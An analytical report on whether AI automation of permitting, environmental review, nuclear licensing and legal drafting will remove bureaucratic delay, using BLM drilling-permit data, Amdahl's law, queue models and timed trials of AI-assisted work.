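# Whether AI-automated government and legal services will erase bureaucratic delay

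## Why government delay matters for fast AI, and what the delay consists of

Bureaucratic delay is the time between asking a public body for a decision and getting one. Building permits, professional licences, environmental reviews and lawsuits all involve it, and it runs from weeks to years. It has lately become part of an argument about artificial intelligence because, if AI systems come to think far faster than people, slow public decisions may be one of the things that stop them from changing the world as quickly. Governments and lawyers are also using AI for the same paperwork, so the delay may not last.

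In this debate, a fast AI is a system that thinks and works many times faster than a person. Estimates of how much faster are guesses. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, put it at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. In *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a month-by-month story, 300,000 copies of one system run at about 50 times human thinking speed by September 2027, so that among the copies "a year passes every week".

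### The argument and the reply

A plan that requires action outside the computer needs things that only an institution can lawfully grant, such as the use of land, a power grid connection, a licence to operate or the standing to bring a case. The institution decides at human pace, because people read the file, hold the hearing and sign the decision. Nobody may lawfully start before the decision arrives, so however quickly the AI drew up the plan, extra thinking speed gains almost nothing during the wait. Amodei compares this to an air force that has run out of planes, where hiring more pilots doesn't help much. Amodei lists laws and the behaviour of governments among the factors that limit what intelligence can do, along with the slowness of experiments and hardware.

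However, some very valuable work needs no permission. The Astral Codex Ten post *My Takeaways From AI 2027* points out that AI systems improving inside a data centre avoid most of the obstacles that factories and regulations present, at least at first. A ban on starting early also only delays those who obey it. Amodei assumes an AI that obeys the law, and treats one that doesn't as a separate safety problem.

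The more important reply is that AI could speed up the human steps themselves. If software can read an application, check it against the rules, sort public comments and draft the decision, then agencies can use AI too, and so can applicants, objectors and courts. Some of these tools already exist. *PermitAI*, a project of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, covers searching, comment-sorting and drafting for environmental permits, though the laboratory describes its tools as ones that "support, not replace" expert decisions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, expects rigid institutional schedules to lag behind technology, but also urges governments to remove the bureaucracy that makes advanced AI hard for them to use. Amodei thinks intelligence will find ways around human limits over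 time, while the economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), thinks institutional and legal limits are more restrictive than Amodei suggests.

Whether the reply works depends on what the waiting is made of.

### What fills the time

Elapsed time is the calendar time from application to final decision. It has at least seven ingredients:

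- touch time, the hours in which someone, or some software, actually works on the case;
- queue time, while the case waits for an official, expert or judge to become free;
- the other party's response time, while the applicant answers a question or repairs a defect;
- statutory waiting periods, the minimum times that a law or rule sets for comment, objection or notice;
- deliberation and bargaining, while people make up their minds and trade conditions;
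- physical work such as surveys, tests and inspections;
- litigation.

Software that reads and writes can cut touch time directly. It may also shorten queues by freeing staff, and shorten response times if applicants have it too. But queues can also grow, because cheap AI work on the applicants' side means more applications. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, expects this for new medicines, where AI would "jam or overload" an approval system that already takes seven or eight years per drug. A 30-day notice period stays at 30 days until somebody changes the rule. The effect on bargaining is harder to predict, because an AI can propose a compromise in seconds but the landowner still has to accept it.

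### One drilling permit, start to finish

An oil company with a lease on US federal land needs an approved application for permit to drill before it can drill a well. Between October 2025 and July 2026, the Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which handles these routine applications, received 4,002 and approved 4,806, including some from earlier years, according to its *FY 2026 Application for Permit to Drill Status Report* (2026).

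Much of the work comes before filing. The federal regulation (as it stood in May 2025, reproduced by CustomsMobile) requires a map of all known wells within a mile, road and drainage designs, the source and route of the water, and plans for handling waste and restoring the ground. Software could draft most of that. But licensed surveyors or engineers have to certify the diagrams of earthworks. The company also has to sign a statement, subject to a law against false statements, that a person has inspected the site and the access route.

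When BLM receives the file, the public notice period and the review for completeness begin together. BLM must give the public at least 30 days' notice before it may approve a well on a federal lease, and it may have to post the notice again if the company moves the well far enough. Within 10 days, BLM tells the company whether the application is complete. It can't be complete until people have visited the site. According to BLM's *Applications for Permits to Drill*, the visit typically includes landowners, resource specialists, the company and sometimes other agencies, and it happens as soon as schedules and the weather allow. This step therefore involves both waiting for a date and physical work. If BLM finds something missing, the company has 45 days to supply it.

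BLM should answer a complete application within 30 days, but it may answer by deferring the decision. It can't approve an application until the requirements of environmental, historic-preservation and endangered-species laws are met. After a deferral, the company has up to two years to supply what BLM requested in its notice, such as data or analysis. BLM and the company can also bargain, with BLM attaching conditions to limit the damage and the company reworking its plan after the site visit. On national forest land, an opponent may be able to appeal the surface plan, and BLM must then wait for the appeal to end. Courts can also order BLM to re-evaluate applications or the leases they depend on.

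BLM's *Time to Complete an Application for Permit to Drill (APD)* (2026) gives an average of 283 days for 2025, with 183 counted as waiting for the company and 100 after the application was complete. This split is only a rough guide to who caused the delay. BLM attributes every day before the application is complete to the company, so the 183 days include BLM's own 10-day check and any wait for an inspection date. The 100 days include deferrals. The figures also include time when a company changed its drilling schedule and left an application on hold. The table divides the days by stage, not by whether anyone was working on the application, so touch time can't be calculated from it.

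In the same table, the average total was 121 days in 2018 and 321 in 2023, and BLM's own part went from 50 days to 170. In its notes on recent delays, BLM mentions changing industry priorities, court decisions and staffing. Of these, only staffing is a problem that faster reading and drafting would obviously relieve. If permit times later fall from 300 days to 200, AI may not be the cause, since the average has already changed by twice as much for other reasons.

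If software reduced BLM's 100 days to zero, the average would fall by about a third, to 183 days. If BLM and the company both worked instantly and the inspection took place the next morning, the 30-day notice would set the total. At present the notice mostly runs alongside slower steps, so it adds no time. Speeding up a step helps only while that step is on the critical path, which is the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another.

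The permit may not be what delays drilling. On 3 August 2026, companies held 9,977 approved permits that were still available for drilling, more than a year and a half's worth of approvals at the current rate. An approval now lasts three years. Many of those wells were approved long ago and are waiting on something other than the government's decision.

### The law behind the permit

BLM must comply with the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to review environmental effects before they decide. The law sets the process for a decision but does not dictate the outcome. NEPA review has three levels. A categorical exclusion is a class of actions that an agency has exempted from detailed review, so the agency only has to check that the project fits the class. An environmental assessment (EA) is a shorter review that the agency uses to determine whether a project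 needs an environmental impact statement (EIS), the most detailed level. For an EIS, the agency announces its intent, publishes a draft, takes comments, publishes a final version and then signs a record of decision.

The EIS gets most of the attention but accounts for about 1% of reviews. The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House office that oversees NEPA, reports in *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) that the median EIS finished in 2024 took 2.2 years from announcement to final statement. That figure includes pauses, which can come from the agency, the applicant, Congress or local controversy. Agencies have not consistently tracked these pauses, so the best-known figure in the field has the same limitation as BLM's table.

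CEQ's regulations required agencies to wait at least 30 days between the final statement and the decision, but the median agency took 2.8 months. The required wait accounts for about a third of that time, and CEQ concluded that other factors accounted for the rest.

Two more procedures govern attempts to speed things up. In notice and comment, an agency publishes a proposed rule and considers the public's responses before finalising it. An agency ordinarily has to do this to rewrite a binding regulation, such as the one on drilling permits. In judicial review, a court examines whether an agency's decision was lawful, not whether it was wise. The court can set the decision aside as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency's record gives no adequate reason for it.

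BLM has run into both at once, and its case shows how saving time by limiting public participation can lead to a longer delay later. In 2018 it replaced its procedure for leasing oil and gas land with a quicker one that gave the public less say. A court found no analysis in the record to justify the change, struck down the disputed parts and restored the older procedure until BLM had completed notice and comment. The Oil and Gas Report's *Federal Lands* quotes the ruling: "Faster and easier lease sales, at the expense of public participation, is not enough."

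### Three meanings of "erase"

People who predict that AI will erase bureaucratic delay could mean that the delay will shrink by a fraction, fall to days, or vanish. It would shrink by a fraction if the wait for a drilling permit fell from 283 days back to 121, as in 2018. It would vanish if software issued the permit while the applicant was still at the screen.

The second has a real example, though AI was not the cause. In May 2025 the US Interior Department approved the Velvet-Wood uranium mine in Utah after an 11-day environmental review, under emergency procedures that allow 14 days for simpler projects and 28 for complex ones. *An 11-day NEPA review?* (Northey, 2025) gives two years as typical. Critics called the approval illegal. In *Interior Rushes Approval of Velvet-Wood Uranium Mine in Utah*, written for the Grand Canyon Trust, a conservation group, Reimondo objected that the public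 would normally have had a chance to comment. Some of the time was therefore saved by omitting public comment.

The eleven days also covered only the review. The owner, Anfield Energy, had submitted its plan in May 2024, according to CIM Magazine's *Trump administration fast-tracks Utah uranium project* (2025). After the federal approval it needed a construction permit from Utah, and it broke ground on 6 November 2025 (World Nuclear News, *Anfield breaks ground at Utah uranium mine*). Then it needed a federal permit for explosives. The first underground blast came in August 2026, with 60 days of water testing and months of pumping still ahead (Lacostales, *Anfield Energy Conducts First Velvet-Wood Underground Blast in Roughly Four Decades*, 2026). In September the company said on Stockwatch (2026) that it was still waiting for state approvals for its water treatment. The review took up a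 little over one per cent of the 27 months from filing to first blast. Much of the rest went to physical work on rock bolts, ventilation and roads.

The three meanings differ greatly for a fast AI. The thinking time that passes before an answer arrives equals the wait multiplied by the AI's speed of thought.

| Wait | At 10 times human speed | At 50 times | At 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes (an instant approval, for illustration) | 1.7 hours | 8 hours | 17 hours |
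| 11 days (Velvet-Wood review) | 3.6 months | 1.5 years | 3 years |
| 30 days (drilling-permit notice) | 10 months | 4 years | 8 years |
| 283 days (average drilling permit, 2025) | 8 years | 39 years | 78 years |
| 2.2 years (median EIS, 2024) | 22 years | 110 years | 220 years |

Halving the time an environmental impact statement takes would be a major success for any permitting reformer, but the remaining delay would still equal 55 years of thinking time for an AI running at 50 times human speed. Even the 11-day review would equal a year and a half.

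A fast AI could use the years of waiting to do other work, pursue a hundred applications at once, or prepare for either answer, but it could not take the steps that depend on the answer. It would also keep finding ways to improve the project under review, though a large enough change to the plan can send the applicant back to an earlier stage.

On the human calendar, a cut from two years to 11 days removes nearly all of the delay for people who live near a mine, however much thinking a computer does in that time. If the worry is how soon AI changes the world people live in, a fall to days would count as erasing the delay for most purposes. But someone relying on institutions to make a fast AI wait for human beings would still have a delay equal to a year and a half of the AI's thinking time, which only the third outcome would end.

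## Models of how much one faster step shortens the whole process

A process can go from years to days only if nearly every part of it speeds up. The formula that shows this treats the time spent on everything except the faster step as fixed. That is correct for a 30-day notice period, but the wait in a queue can change when another step speeds up.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law comes from computer engineering, where it gives the gain from speeding up one part of a program. It works equally well for a permit:

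S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of elapsed time that the step took before it was sped up, s is how many times faster that step becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole process becomes.

Suppose document work takes up 40% of the elapsed time and AI makes it 10 times faster. Document work then shrinks to 4% of the original total while the other 60% stays the same, so elapsed time falls by 36%. Even an infinitely fast AI would reduce elapsed time by only 40%.

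Most of the gain also comes from the first increases in speed. Doubling the speed of the document work saves 20% of the total time, while making it 50 times faster saves 39%, only slightly more than making it 10 times faster. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, gives an example with a smaller gain. If a stage takes 20% of the time, a tool that does it 20 times faster makes the whole job only 1.235 times faster, and even an infinitely fast tool would make it only 1.25 times faster.

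The law can also be used to calculate how much of a process must be sped up to meet a given target. Cutting the median environmental impact statement from 2.2 years to the 11 days of the Velvet-Wood review would require the process to run 73 times faster. That is impossible unless at least 98.6% of the elapsed time can be sped up. If only 40% can, the best result is about 1.3 years.

The law is hard to apply because p is seldom known, as with BLM's drilling permits. Steps also overlap, so p has to be measured along the critical path, which can change as a step gets faster. If two steps run at the same time and take 40 and 30 days, making the longer one instant saves only 10 days, because the 30-day step then sets the total.

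Which parts of the process stay slow also depends on the case. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same equation to AI-assisted work in general, and treats human judgement on the unfamiliar parts of a task as the share that does not speed up. On this view, a routine permit could become very quick while a first-of-a-kind project takes almost as long as before. The paper also notes that fast agents could be used to get through more routine work in the same time. An agency that did this would decide more cases a year without deciding its hardest case any sooner.

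### Queues

When each case takes less work, the official reaches the next one sooner and everybody further back moves up. The simplest queue formula is

W = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

W is the average time a case spends in the office, waiting plus work. Capacity is the number of cases an official can finish in a day, and arrivals is the number that come in each day. The formula assumes one official, cases that arrive at random and vary randomly in length, and capacity greater than arrivals.

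If an office can process 10 cases a day and receives 9 a day, a case takes one day on average, of which a tenth is work and the rest is waiting. If software raises capacity to 15 cases a day, the average falls to 0.17 days. The work on each case falls by a third, but elapsed time falls by 83%. Amdahl's law, with work as 10% of the total and the queue held fixed, would give a fall of about 3%.

The same sensitivity can also lengthen waits. If the software makes applying easier and arrivals rise to 14 a day, the average wait returns to its original 1 day. At 14.5 arrivals a day, it doubles to 2 days. In both cases the office would be deciding over 50% more cases than before, but applicants would wait as long or longer. Once arrivals exceed capacity, the formula no longer applies, and the backlog grows until arrivals fall or capacity rises.

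These exact figures won't apply to real agencies, which have many officials and can move staff to where they are most needed. But waiting times in real agencies also rise steeply as an office nears full capacity, so forecasting them requires forecasting the number of applications too.

### A model of nuclear licensing

Both effects appear in a model of how AI might speed up the approval of nuclear reactors. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can certify a standard reactor design before anyone chooses a site for it. NRC staff examine the application and send the company formal questions, called requests for additional information. NuScale filed the best-known recent application, for a small reactor, at the end of 2016.

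*Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one cycle of question and answer between a regulator and a company takes 60 to 90 days. The researchers, from the US national laboratories Argonne and Idaho, propose that the two sides' AI agents exchange information directly, with every message kept in a signed, permanent record. The agents could settle simple factual questions themselves, but a named person would have to sign anything legally binding, such as a formal request or a safety report.

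To see what the questions are about, Dave and colleagues had a language model sort 1,236 documents from the files of advanced reactor applications. Answers to formal requests made up 69% of them. The analysis found that 95% of the documents went ahead without a "blocking issue", while the other 5% were waiting on something like NRC guidance or a supplier's data. Dave and colleagues treat the 95% as the opportunity for automation, but it is a share of documents, and a few blocked questions can take up most of the review time.

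The timeline model assumes 4,000 requests in four tiers of difficulty. Routine requests need a factual answer, standard ones need analysis by established methods, and complex ones need in-depth engineering work across several branches of the agency. Novel requests involve methods or safety criteria that nobody has used before.

| Input | Routine | Standard | Complex | Novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
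| Share of requests | 12% | 24% | 57% | 7% |
| AI drafting time | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| Physics computation | none | 0.5 days | 5 days | 15 days |
| Minimum human review | none | 1 day | 3 days | 7 days |
| Human reviews finished per day | 100 | 30 | 12.5 | 3 |
| Requests that can proceed at once | 100% | 98% | 93% | 87% |
| Rounds in a chain of dependent requests | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
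| Routing per round, AI inside each organisation only | 15 days | 20 days | 25 days | 30 days |
| Routing per round, agents in direct contact | 5 days | 5 days | 5 days | 5 days |

Some requests can go out together in one batch. Others form chains, in which each question depends on the answer to the one before. For each tier the calculation is:

- processing time = the longer of AI drafting and physics computation;
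- review queue = the longer of the minimum review and (requests in the batch ÷ reviews per day);
- batch time = processing + review queue + routing;
- chain time = rounds × (processing + minimum review + routing).

The critical path is the tier with the largest sum of batch time and chain time. Dave and colleagues divide that sum by 30 to convert it to months, then add a fixed 6 months for discussions before the application.

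The novel tier takes the longest. Of its 291 requests, 252 go in the batch and 39 in chains. Processing takes 15 days, because the six hours of drafting run alongside 15 days of simulation. Human experts need 84 days to get through 252 drafts at three a day. With direct contact between agents, the batch takes 15 + 84 + 5 = 104 days and the chain takes 6 × (15 + 7 + 5) = 162 days. The total is 266 days, or 8.9 months, and the pre-application period brings it to about 15 months. The 39 chained requests, about 1% of the 4,000, therefore account for three-fifths of the review time.

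If each organisation uses AI internally but still communicates with the others through the formal human channel, routing takes 30 days a round. The batch then takes 129 days and the chain 312, or about 21 months in all, compared with 42 months when people do everything. Direct contact is six months faster because it saves 25 days on each of seven rounds, one for the batch and six for the chain.

Dave and colleagues also vary the share of human labour the AI replaces. For novel requests under direct contact, the share ranges from 40% in their conservative scenario to 65% in their optimistic one. Across that range, the estimated cost of the review falls from $44 million to $21 million, compared with $89 million at baseline, but the timeline stays at 15 months. They explain that the experts' queue and the fixed delays in each round set the schedule.

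In the equations, the automation rate affects only cost. The experts finish three novel reviews a day whether the AI does 40% of the labour or 65%. In actual licensing, experts with less to do on each request might get through more of them, which would shorten the timeline. Dave and colleagues fixed the experts' pace in advance, so the constant 15 months follows from that choice and is not evidence that better AI would make no difference to the timeline.

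The published inputs are enough to rerun the model. The first three rows of the table below are the published results, to one decimal place where the equations give it. The other rows are calculations made for this report, each starting from the case where the agents are in direct contact.

| Case | Months |
|---|---|
| People only (baseline) | 42 |
| AI inside each organisation | 20.7 |
| Agents in direct contact | 14.9 |
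| Instant AI drafting | 14.9 |
| Twice as many human reviews per day | 13.5 |
| Physics computation near zero | 13.2 |
| Human review time at zero | 10.7 |
| Human review at zero, physics near zero | 7.2 |
| The same, with no routing delay | 6.1 |

In the model, instant drafting saves no time, because even an AI that thinks a hundred times faster would still have to wait for the physics simulation after finishing its draft. Speeding up the simulation helps only a little, because human review of the complex tier then becomes the bottleneck. That tier has over 2,000 requests waiting for review and needs about 14.2 months by itself, so even removing every novel request would save only about three weeks.

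If human review took no time and physical processes took almost none, the process would still take 7.2 months, 6 of them for the pre-application period. An AI running at 50 times human speed could do 25 years' worth of human thinking in those 6 months.

### Which of the remaining months a decision could remove

The 14.9 months consist of 6 for the pre-application period, 4.2 for human review, 3.5 for physics computation and 1.2 for routing. Only the computation time is physically necessary, and perhaps not all of it.

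The pre-application period is the largest part of the process and may be the easiest to change. The NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022) describes NuScale's early discussions with the agency as voluntary. A company could skip them, but the NRC credits them with settling some important issues before the application arrived, so answering extra questions later might take back part of the time saved. The discussions consist largely of papers and meetings, and AI could help with the papers.

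Human review would take less time if the NRC hired more experts or had them check only a sample of the routine drafts. Hiring is slow, though. Dave and colleagues cite an average of 148 days to fill a post at the agency in 2023. Removing human review altogether would be a much larger step, which they rule out because they say the law gives regulatory authority to accountable officials, not software.

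To reduce the routing delay, the two sides would have to agree on a channel, and the NRC would have to accept machine messages as part of its official record. Dave and colleagues expect this to need new rules and staff guidance, and they think such institutional barriers are the main obstacle, more than the technology.

Dave and colleagues assume that language models can't shorten the physics simulations, which use specialised engineering codes. More computing power or faster approximations might, but the regulator would first have to trust the approximations. The regulator could also ask for fewer simulations, but it would then know less about the reactor.

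Management changes have already saved this much time without AI agents. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025), running reviews in parallel, managing them better and changing how the NRC works with its advisory committee cut construction permit schedules by up to eight months, more than the six months the model attributes to direct contact between agents. Those permits are a different kind of approval, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that some of the delay wasn't caused by how fast people read or write.

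### Testing the model

The weakest part of the headline result is its 42-month baseline. This was the NRC's planned schedule for the NuScale safety review, from acceptance of the application to the final safety report. It excluded the pre-application phase, which lasted eight years according to *Recommendations for Enhancing the Safety Focus of New Reactor Regulatory Reviews* (2018), a report by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group. The 15-month figure includes six months of pre-application. Without those six months, the modeled review time falls from 42 months to about 9, a larger cut than the published 65%. If pre-application is counted, the baseline should be years longer.

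In *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, a set of slides from May, Dave (2026) compared the same 15 months with a different baseline of seven years. That would be a cut of 82%, but the slides still give 65%. Dave and colleagues also ran the timeline equations only for the two AI cases, so they skipped the obvious test of whether the equations produce roughly 42 months when people do the work.

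Many of the inputs are estimates, as Dave and colleagues acknowledge for the automation rates. They support those rates with studies of consultants, programmers and other office workers, none of them about reactor licensing. The labour total is better supported. Their figures imply about 356,000 hours for the regulator and the company together, which is believable given that NRC figures for six design certifications range from 108,000 to 257,104 staff hours.

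The number of requests is less certain. The Nuclear Energy Institute counted 7,345 for an earlier design, the ESBWR, and 1,111 for NuScale in the first nine months of its review. Rerunning the model with 7,345 requests gives 18.9 months, longer than the 18-month limit that a 2025 executive order set for reactor reviews. With 2,000 requests, it gives 13.5 months. Dave and colleagues keep the number fixed, but a regulator's agent can ask follow-up questions with almost no effort. If even a modest share of the extra questions went to a human expert, the queue would lengthen as the simple formula predicts.

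A more serious question is how much of the 60 to 90 days in each cycle goes to engineering, because a direct channel will remove only the time spent on mail and signatures. The NRC had proposed that NuScale answer each request within 30 days, and NuScale asked for 60 to give better answers. It met the 60-day target for about 70% of the requests on its main application. In a log of the requests that the NRC (2019) published, many answers came about two months after the question. Some of that time surely went on drafting and internal approval, which AI could shorten. But the delayed answers were often on the hardest issues, and NuScale was still testing and redesigning parts of the reactor during the review, including valves in the emergency cooling system.

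The model omits redesign and physical testing. If each novel round needed 60 days of engineering instead of 15 days of computation, the total would rise from 15 months to about 25 (again this reference's own calculation). Sixty days is probably too high an average, since many answers need no redesign. Still, changing this one uncertain input adds about 10 months, which is more than the entire saving claimed for direct contact.

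Dave and colleagues argue that the cost and delay are concentrated in the exchange between the two organisations, citing the $500 million and 2 million labour hours NuScale spent. But NuScale has said that it spent this money and time developing the information needed for its application. The figures therefore mainly reflect the work of designing and documenting a reactor, and are weak evidence of the cost of sending questions back and forth.

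Some delays came from disagreement. *Lessons-Learned from the Design Certification Review* (Bergman, 2021), a letter to the NRC from NuScale's head of regulatory affairs, describes a dispute over what one safety rule required for controlling the nuclear reaction after an accident. NuScale set out its position in a paper, and the NRC staff completed their own two years later. Bergman wanted a neutral person to decide such disputes quickly. Faster messages would have revealed the disagreement sooner, but somebody would still have had to decide who was right.

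In their pilot, Dave and colleagues staged a mock review of a fault-detection program for a sodium test facility, with their own agents playing both regulator and applicant. In one exchange, the agents dealt with two rounds of factual questions, on settings such as the false-alarm rate, in under two minutes. In the other, the regulator's agent found that the test reports had not been through independent quality checks and drafted a formal request. The demonstration stopped there because the answer would have required human engineers. The pilot showed that software can handle the easy questions and recognise at least one hard one. It does not settle how much the whole process would shorten, because that depends on how long the hard questions take to answer, which Dave and colleagues did not measure.

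Finally, the model leaves out whole stages of the process. By law, an independent advisory committee must review reactor designs, and it held about 40 meetings on NuScale, by Bergman's count. According to the NRC's *Application Review Schedule for the NuScale US600 Design*, the committee finished its last phase more than seven months after the staff finished the draft under review, partly because NuScale changed the design again. After the safety report, the NRC had to write the certification into a regulation. It gave the public 60 days to comment, then extended this to 105, according to NRC records. The final rule, *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023), came out about 29 months after the safety report.

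A licence to build or run a particular plant can also involve a hearing. The Nuclear Energy Institute told the NRC that hearings and the initial check of an application had in some cases added 18 months. Opponents can also sue. The model has no term for hearings or litigation.

Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of how much these omissions matter. NuScale waited about 73 months from filing to final rule, and the safety review took 41 of them. If AI cut the review to the model's 9 months and nothing else changed, the applicant would wait about 40 months. The total wait would fall by 44%, even though the review would be more than four times faster.

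## Trials of AI on drafting, searching and reviewing documents

Researchers have timed people doing legal and office work with and without AI, and asked experts to grade documents that AI wrote. Law students with AI usually finished 12% to 37% sooner, and British civil servants reported saving about 20 minutes a day. These savings are in touch time, the time people spend actively working on a task, and none of the trials recorded whether anyone received a permit or a judgment earlier.

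### Drafting environmental impact statements

In *DraftNEPABench*, a 2026 paper from PNNL and the AI company OpenAI, Acharya, Lakha and colleagues tested whether AI could write parts of an environmental impact statement. Nineteen specialists who had drafted such statements chose sections from published ones and turned each into an assignment. The 102 assignments drew on statements from 18 federal agencies and one Hawaii state agency, and covered subjects such as water, wildlife and noise. Each assignment listed what the section had to contain and supplied the sources, six on average. The published section, typically about 1,270 words long, served as the model answer.

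The marks ran from 1, for a seriously flawed or irrelevant draft, to 5, for a fully correct and complete one. A 3 meant the draft was partly correct, and a 4 meant it was mostly correct with minor omissions.

Acharya and colleagues tested three coding agents, programs that let a language model open files, search the web and revise its work in steps. Codex CLI ran OpenAI's GPT-5, Gemini CLI ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Code ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On average they took between 8 and 14 minutes per draft. The specialists marked drafts for 25 of the assignments and gave Claude Code an average of 4.10, Gemini CLI 3.43 and Codex CLI 3.19.

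Those marks are somewhat generous because the agents wrote five drafts for each assignment, and the specialists saw only the one that language models had rated highest. An agency could also generate five drafts and keep the best, but for a new project it would have no finished section to compare the drafts with.

The drafts generally read well but were weaker on facts. The specialists found data in the wrong place, vague geography, faulty citations and stock phrases that could have described any project. Some of the Codex drafts needed more work than writing the section without AI would have. Claude Code's drafts sometimes matched or beat the published text, but they tended to be long, and NEPA documents have length limits. Simple descriptions of existing conditions, such as air quality, were more reliable than sections that required combining data or exercising judgement. Acharya and colleagues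 add that their marking scheme doesn't fully cover whether a draft would survive a legal challenge.

When OpenAI (2026) announced the benchmark, it also estimated time savings of 1 to 5 hours per subsection, or up to roughly 15% of drafting time, and attributed the estimate to the 19 specialists. The experiment measured the quality of the drafts and how long the software ran, but it did not time anyone finishing a section with and without help, so the estimate is closer to an informed opinion than a measurement.

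If 5 hours is 15% of the work, a subsection takes about 33 hours. An agent can produce a first draft in a quarter of an hour, but the specialists would still expect to spend about 28 hours on the subsection, presumably mostly on checking facts, fixing citations and deciding what the analysis should conclude.

The 15% figure is probably too low now. All three companies have released stronger models since the test, and Acharya and colleagues caution that newer ones may give different results. Newer agents seem better at finishing long assignments. In *DRAFT-Bench* (2026), a similarly named November test of commercial design work, an agent called Astra completed all 43 assignments and Claude completed 35. But some work that earned full marks for structure still had problems with its content, and independent experts had not yet checked the scoring. Better models will therefore reduce drafting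 time further, but it is less clear how much checking they will save.

Even if drafting took up the entire 2.2 years of a median impact statement, a 15% saving in drafting time would remove only about four months. OpenAI expects approval times for federally reviewed infrastructure to fall "from months to weeks", which would require much more than faster drafting.

### How a 50% gain fits with a 15% one

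PNNL also advertises "efficiency gains of up to 50%" for the experts who carry out NEPA reviews. Its detailed slides give a gain of around 50% for only one part of that work, "NEPA research", which means finding old review documents with a search tool and asking a chatbot about them. The figure comes from a summary of feedback from beta testers, who numbered more than 700, and the slides give no method for calculating it.

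The same slides give 15% for drafting and an average of 94% for sorting and summarising public comments. These figures don't conflict, because they describe different parts of the work. To see how they combine, suppose a review takes 100 hours of staff time, divided as follows:

| Task | Hours before | Saving | Hours after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching old documents | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Sorting comments | 10 | 94% | 0.6 |
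| Drafting | 70 | 15% | 59.5 |
| Total | 100 | 30% | 70.1 |

The division of hours is invented, but it shows how the largest percentage saving can save the fewest hours. Here, the 15% saving on drafting saves more hours than the 94% saving on comments because drafting takes up so much more of the job.

Software also saves time on sorting public comments but not on answering them. At PNNL's reported speed of over 2,500 comments an hour, it could sort 10,000 comments in four hours. The comment period would still be just as long, and someone would still have to decide whether each objection had merit.

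### One reactor chapter in a day

The largest time saving in any of these trials comes from nuclear licensing. The US Department of Energy (2026) reported in March that an AI tool, Everstar's Gordian, had produced a 208-page licensing document in one day, a job that typically takes a team four to six weeks. The tool converted a preliminary safety analysis, which experts had written for the department's own approval process, into the form the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires for a commercial licence.

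Much of the engineering was therefore done before the day began. Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) adds that the document was one chapter of an application for a generic reactor design, and that experts had also written detailed instructions for each step of the conversion. The department says the job usually takes four to six weeks, but no team did the same job without the software for comparison.

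An expert then checked the chapter for accuracy, consistency and missing information. A department spokesperson told Nuclear News that the expert found it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first version that others will revise. The tool had trouble distinguishing a reactor's safety limit, which it must not exceed, from its normal operating range. Confusing the two in a real application could be serious. The chapter was also incomplete because its sources were incomplete, though the tool flagged many of the gaps.

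The developers still planned to build a tool for recording and resolving discrepancies, and an AI reviewer to compare drafts with NRC guidance. They also planned a pilot using approved safety analyses instead of preliminary ones. Neither the department nor Nuclear News reports how many hours the expert spent on the check, so the net saving is unknown.

All of this happens before the company files its application, whereas NuScale's 73 months began on the day it filed. If several teams write the chapters at the same time, producing every chapter in a day would save only about as long as the slowest one takes. The department also cites a study by its National Reactor Innovation Center, which estimated that AI could cut both document preparation and regulatory review cycles by as much as 50%. The one-day chapter tested only the preparation.

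### Law students with and without AI

Trials in law give better evidence about how long tasks take, because the researchers choose at random who gets AI and time everyone. But the participants are law students, not practising lawyers.

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first such trial, which used OpenAI's GPT-4. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) covers a test of two newer tools: o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons through a problem before answering, and Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources first. The detailed figures for these trials come from Legal Futures' *AI helps lawyers complete work quicker, study finds* and LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025). Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a 2026 trial by four of the school's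 professors, in which students had to combine several legal sources into one account of the law. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a tool built for a Los Angeles court.

| Trial | Students | Task | Time with AI | Quality with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, GPT-4 | about 60 | Four drafting tasks | 12–32% less | Slightly and unevenly better |
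| Schwarcz and colleagues, o1-preview | 127 in the whole trial | Six legal assignments | 12–28% less on five | 10–28% better on four |
| Schwarcz and colleagues, Vincent AI | (same trial) | (same six) | 14–37% less on five | 8–15% better on four |
| Minnesota Law | about 100 | Combining legal sources | Less (no figure) | 50–70% better |
| Worledge and colleagues | 66 | Checking debt cases | 26% less | 6% more accurate |

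Between GPT-4 and o1-preview, the quality of the work improved much more than its speed. The comparison is loose because the tasks differed, but the result makes sense if people spend most of the remaining time reading and thinking about what the AI wrote. Both models are now old. A current model might do the whole assignment by itself in minutes, and the total time would then depend almost entirely on how carefully the lawyer checked the work.

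Schwarcz and colleagues also report productivity gains of 50% to 130%. The higher figures must reflect better work as well as faster work, because even the largest cut in time, 37%, would let someone do only 59% more work in the same time.

When the Minnesota students used AI to revise a finished memo, weak drafts often improved but strong ones sometimes got worse. The type of help also mattered in an earlier trial with 206 law students, cited by Worledge and colleagues. AI highlighting of the important passages cut the time by 30%, while AI summaries alone saved no time.

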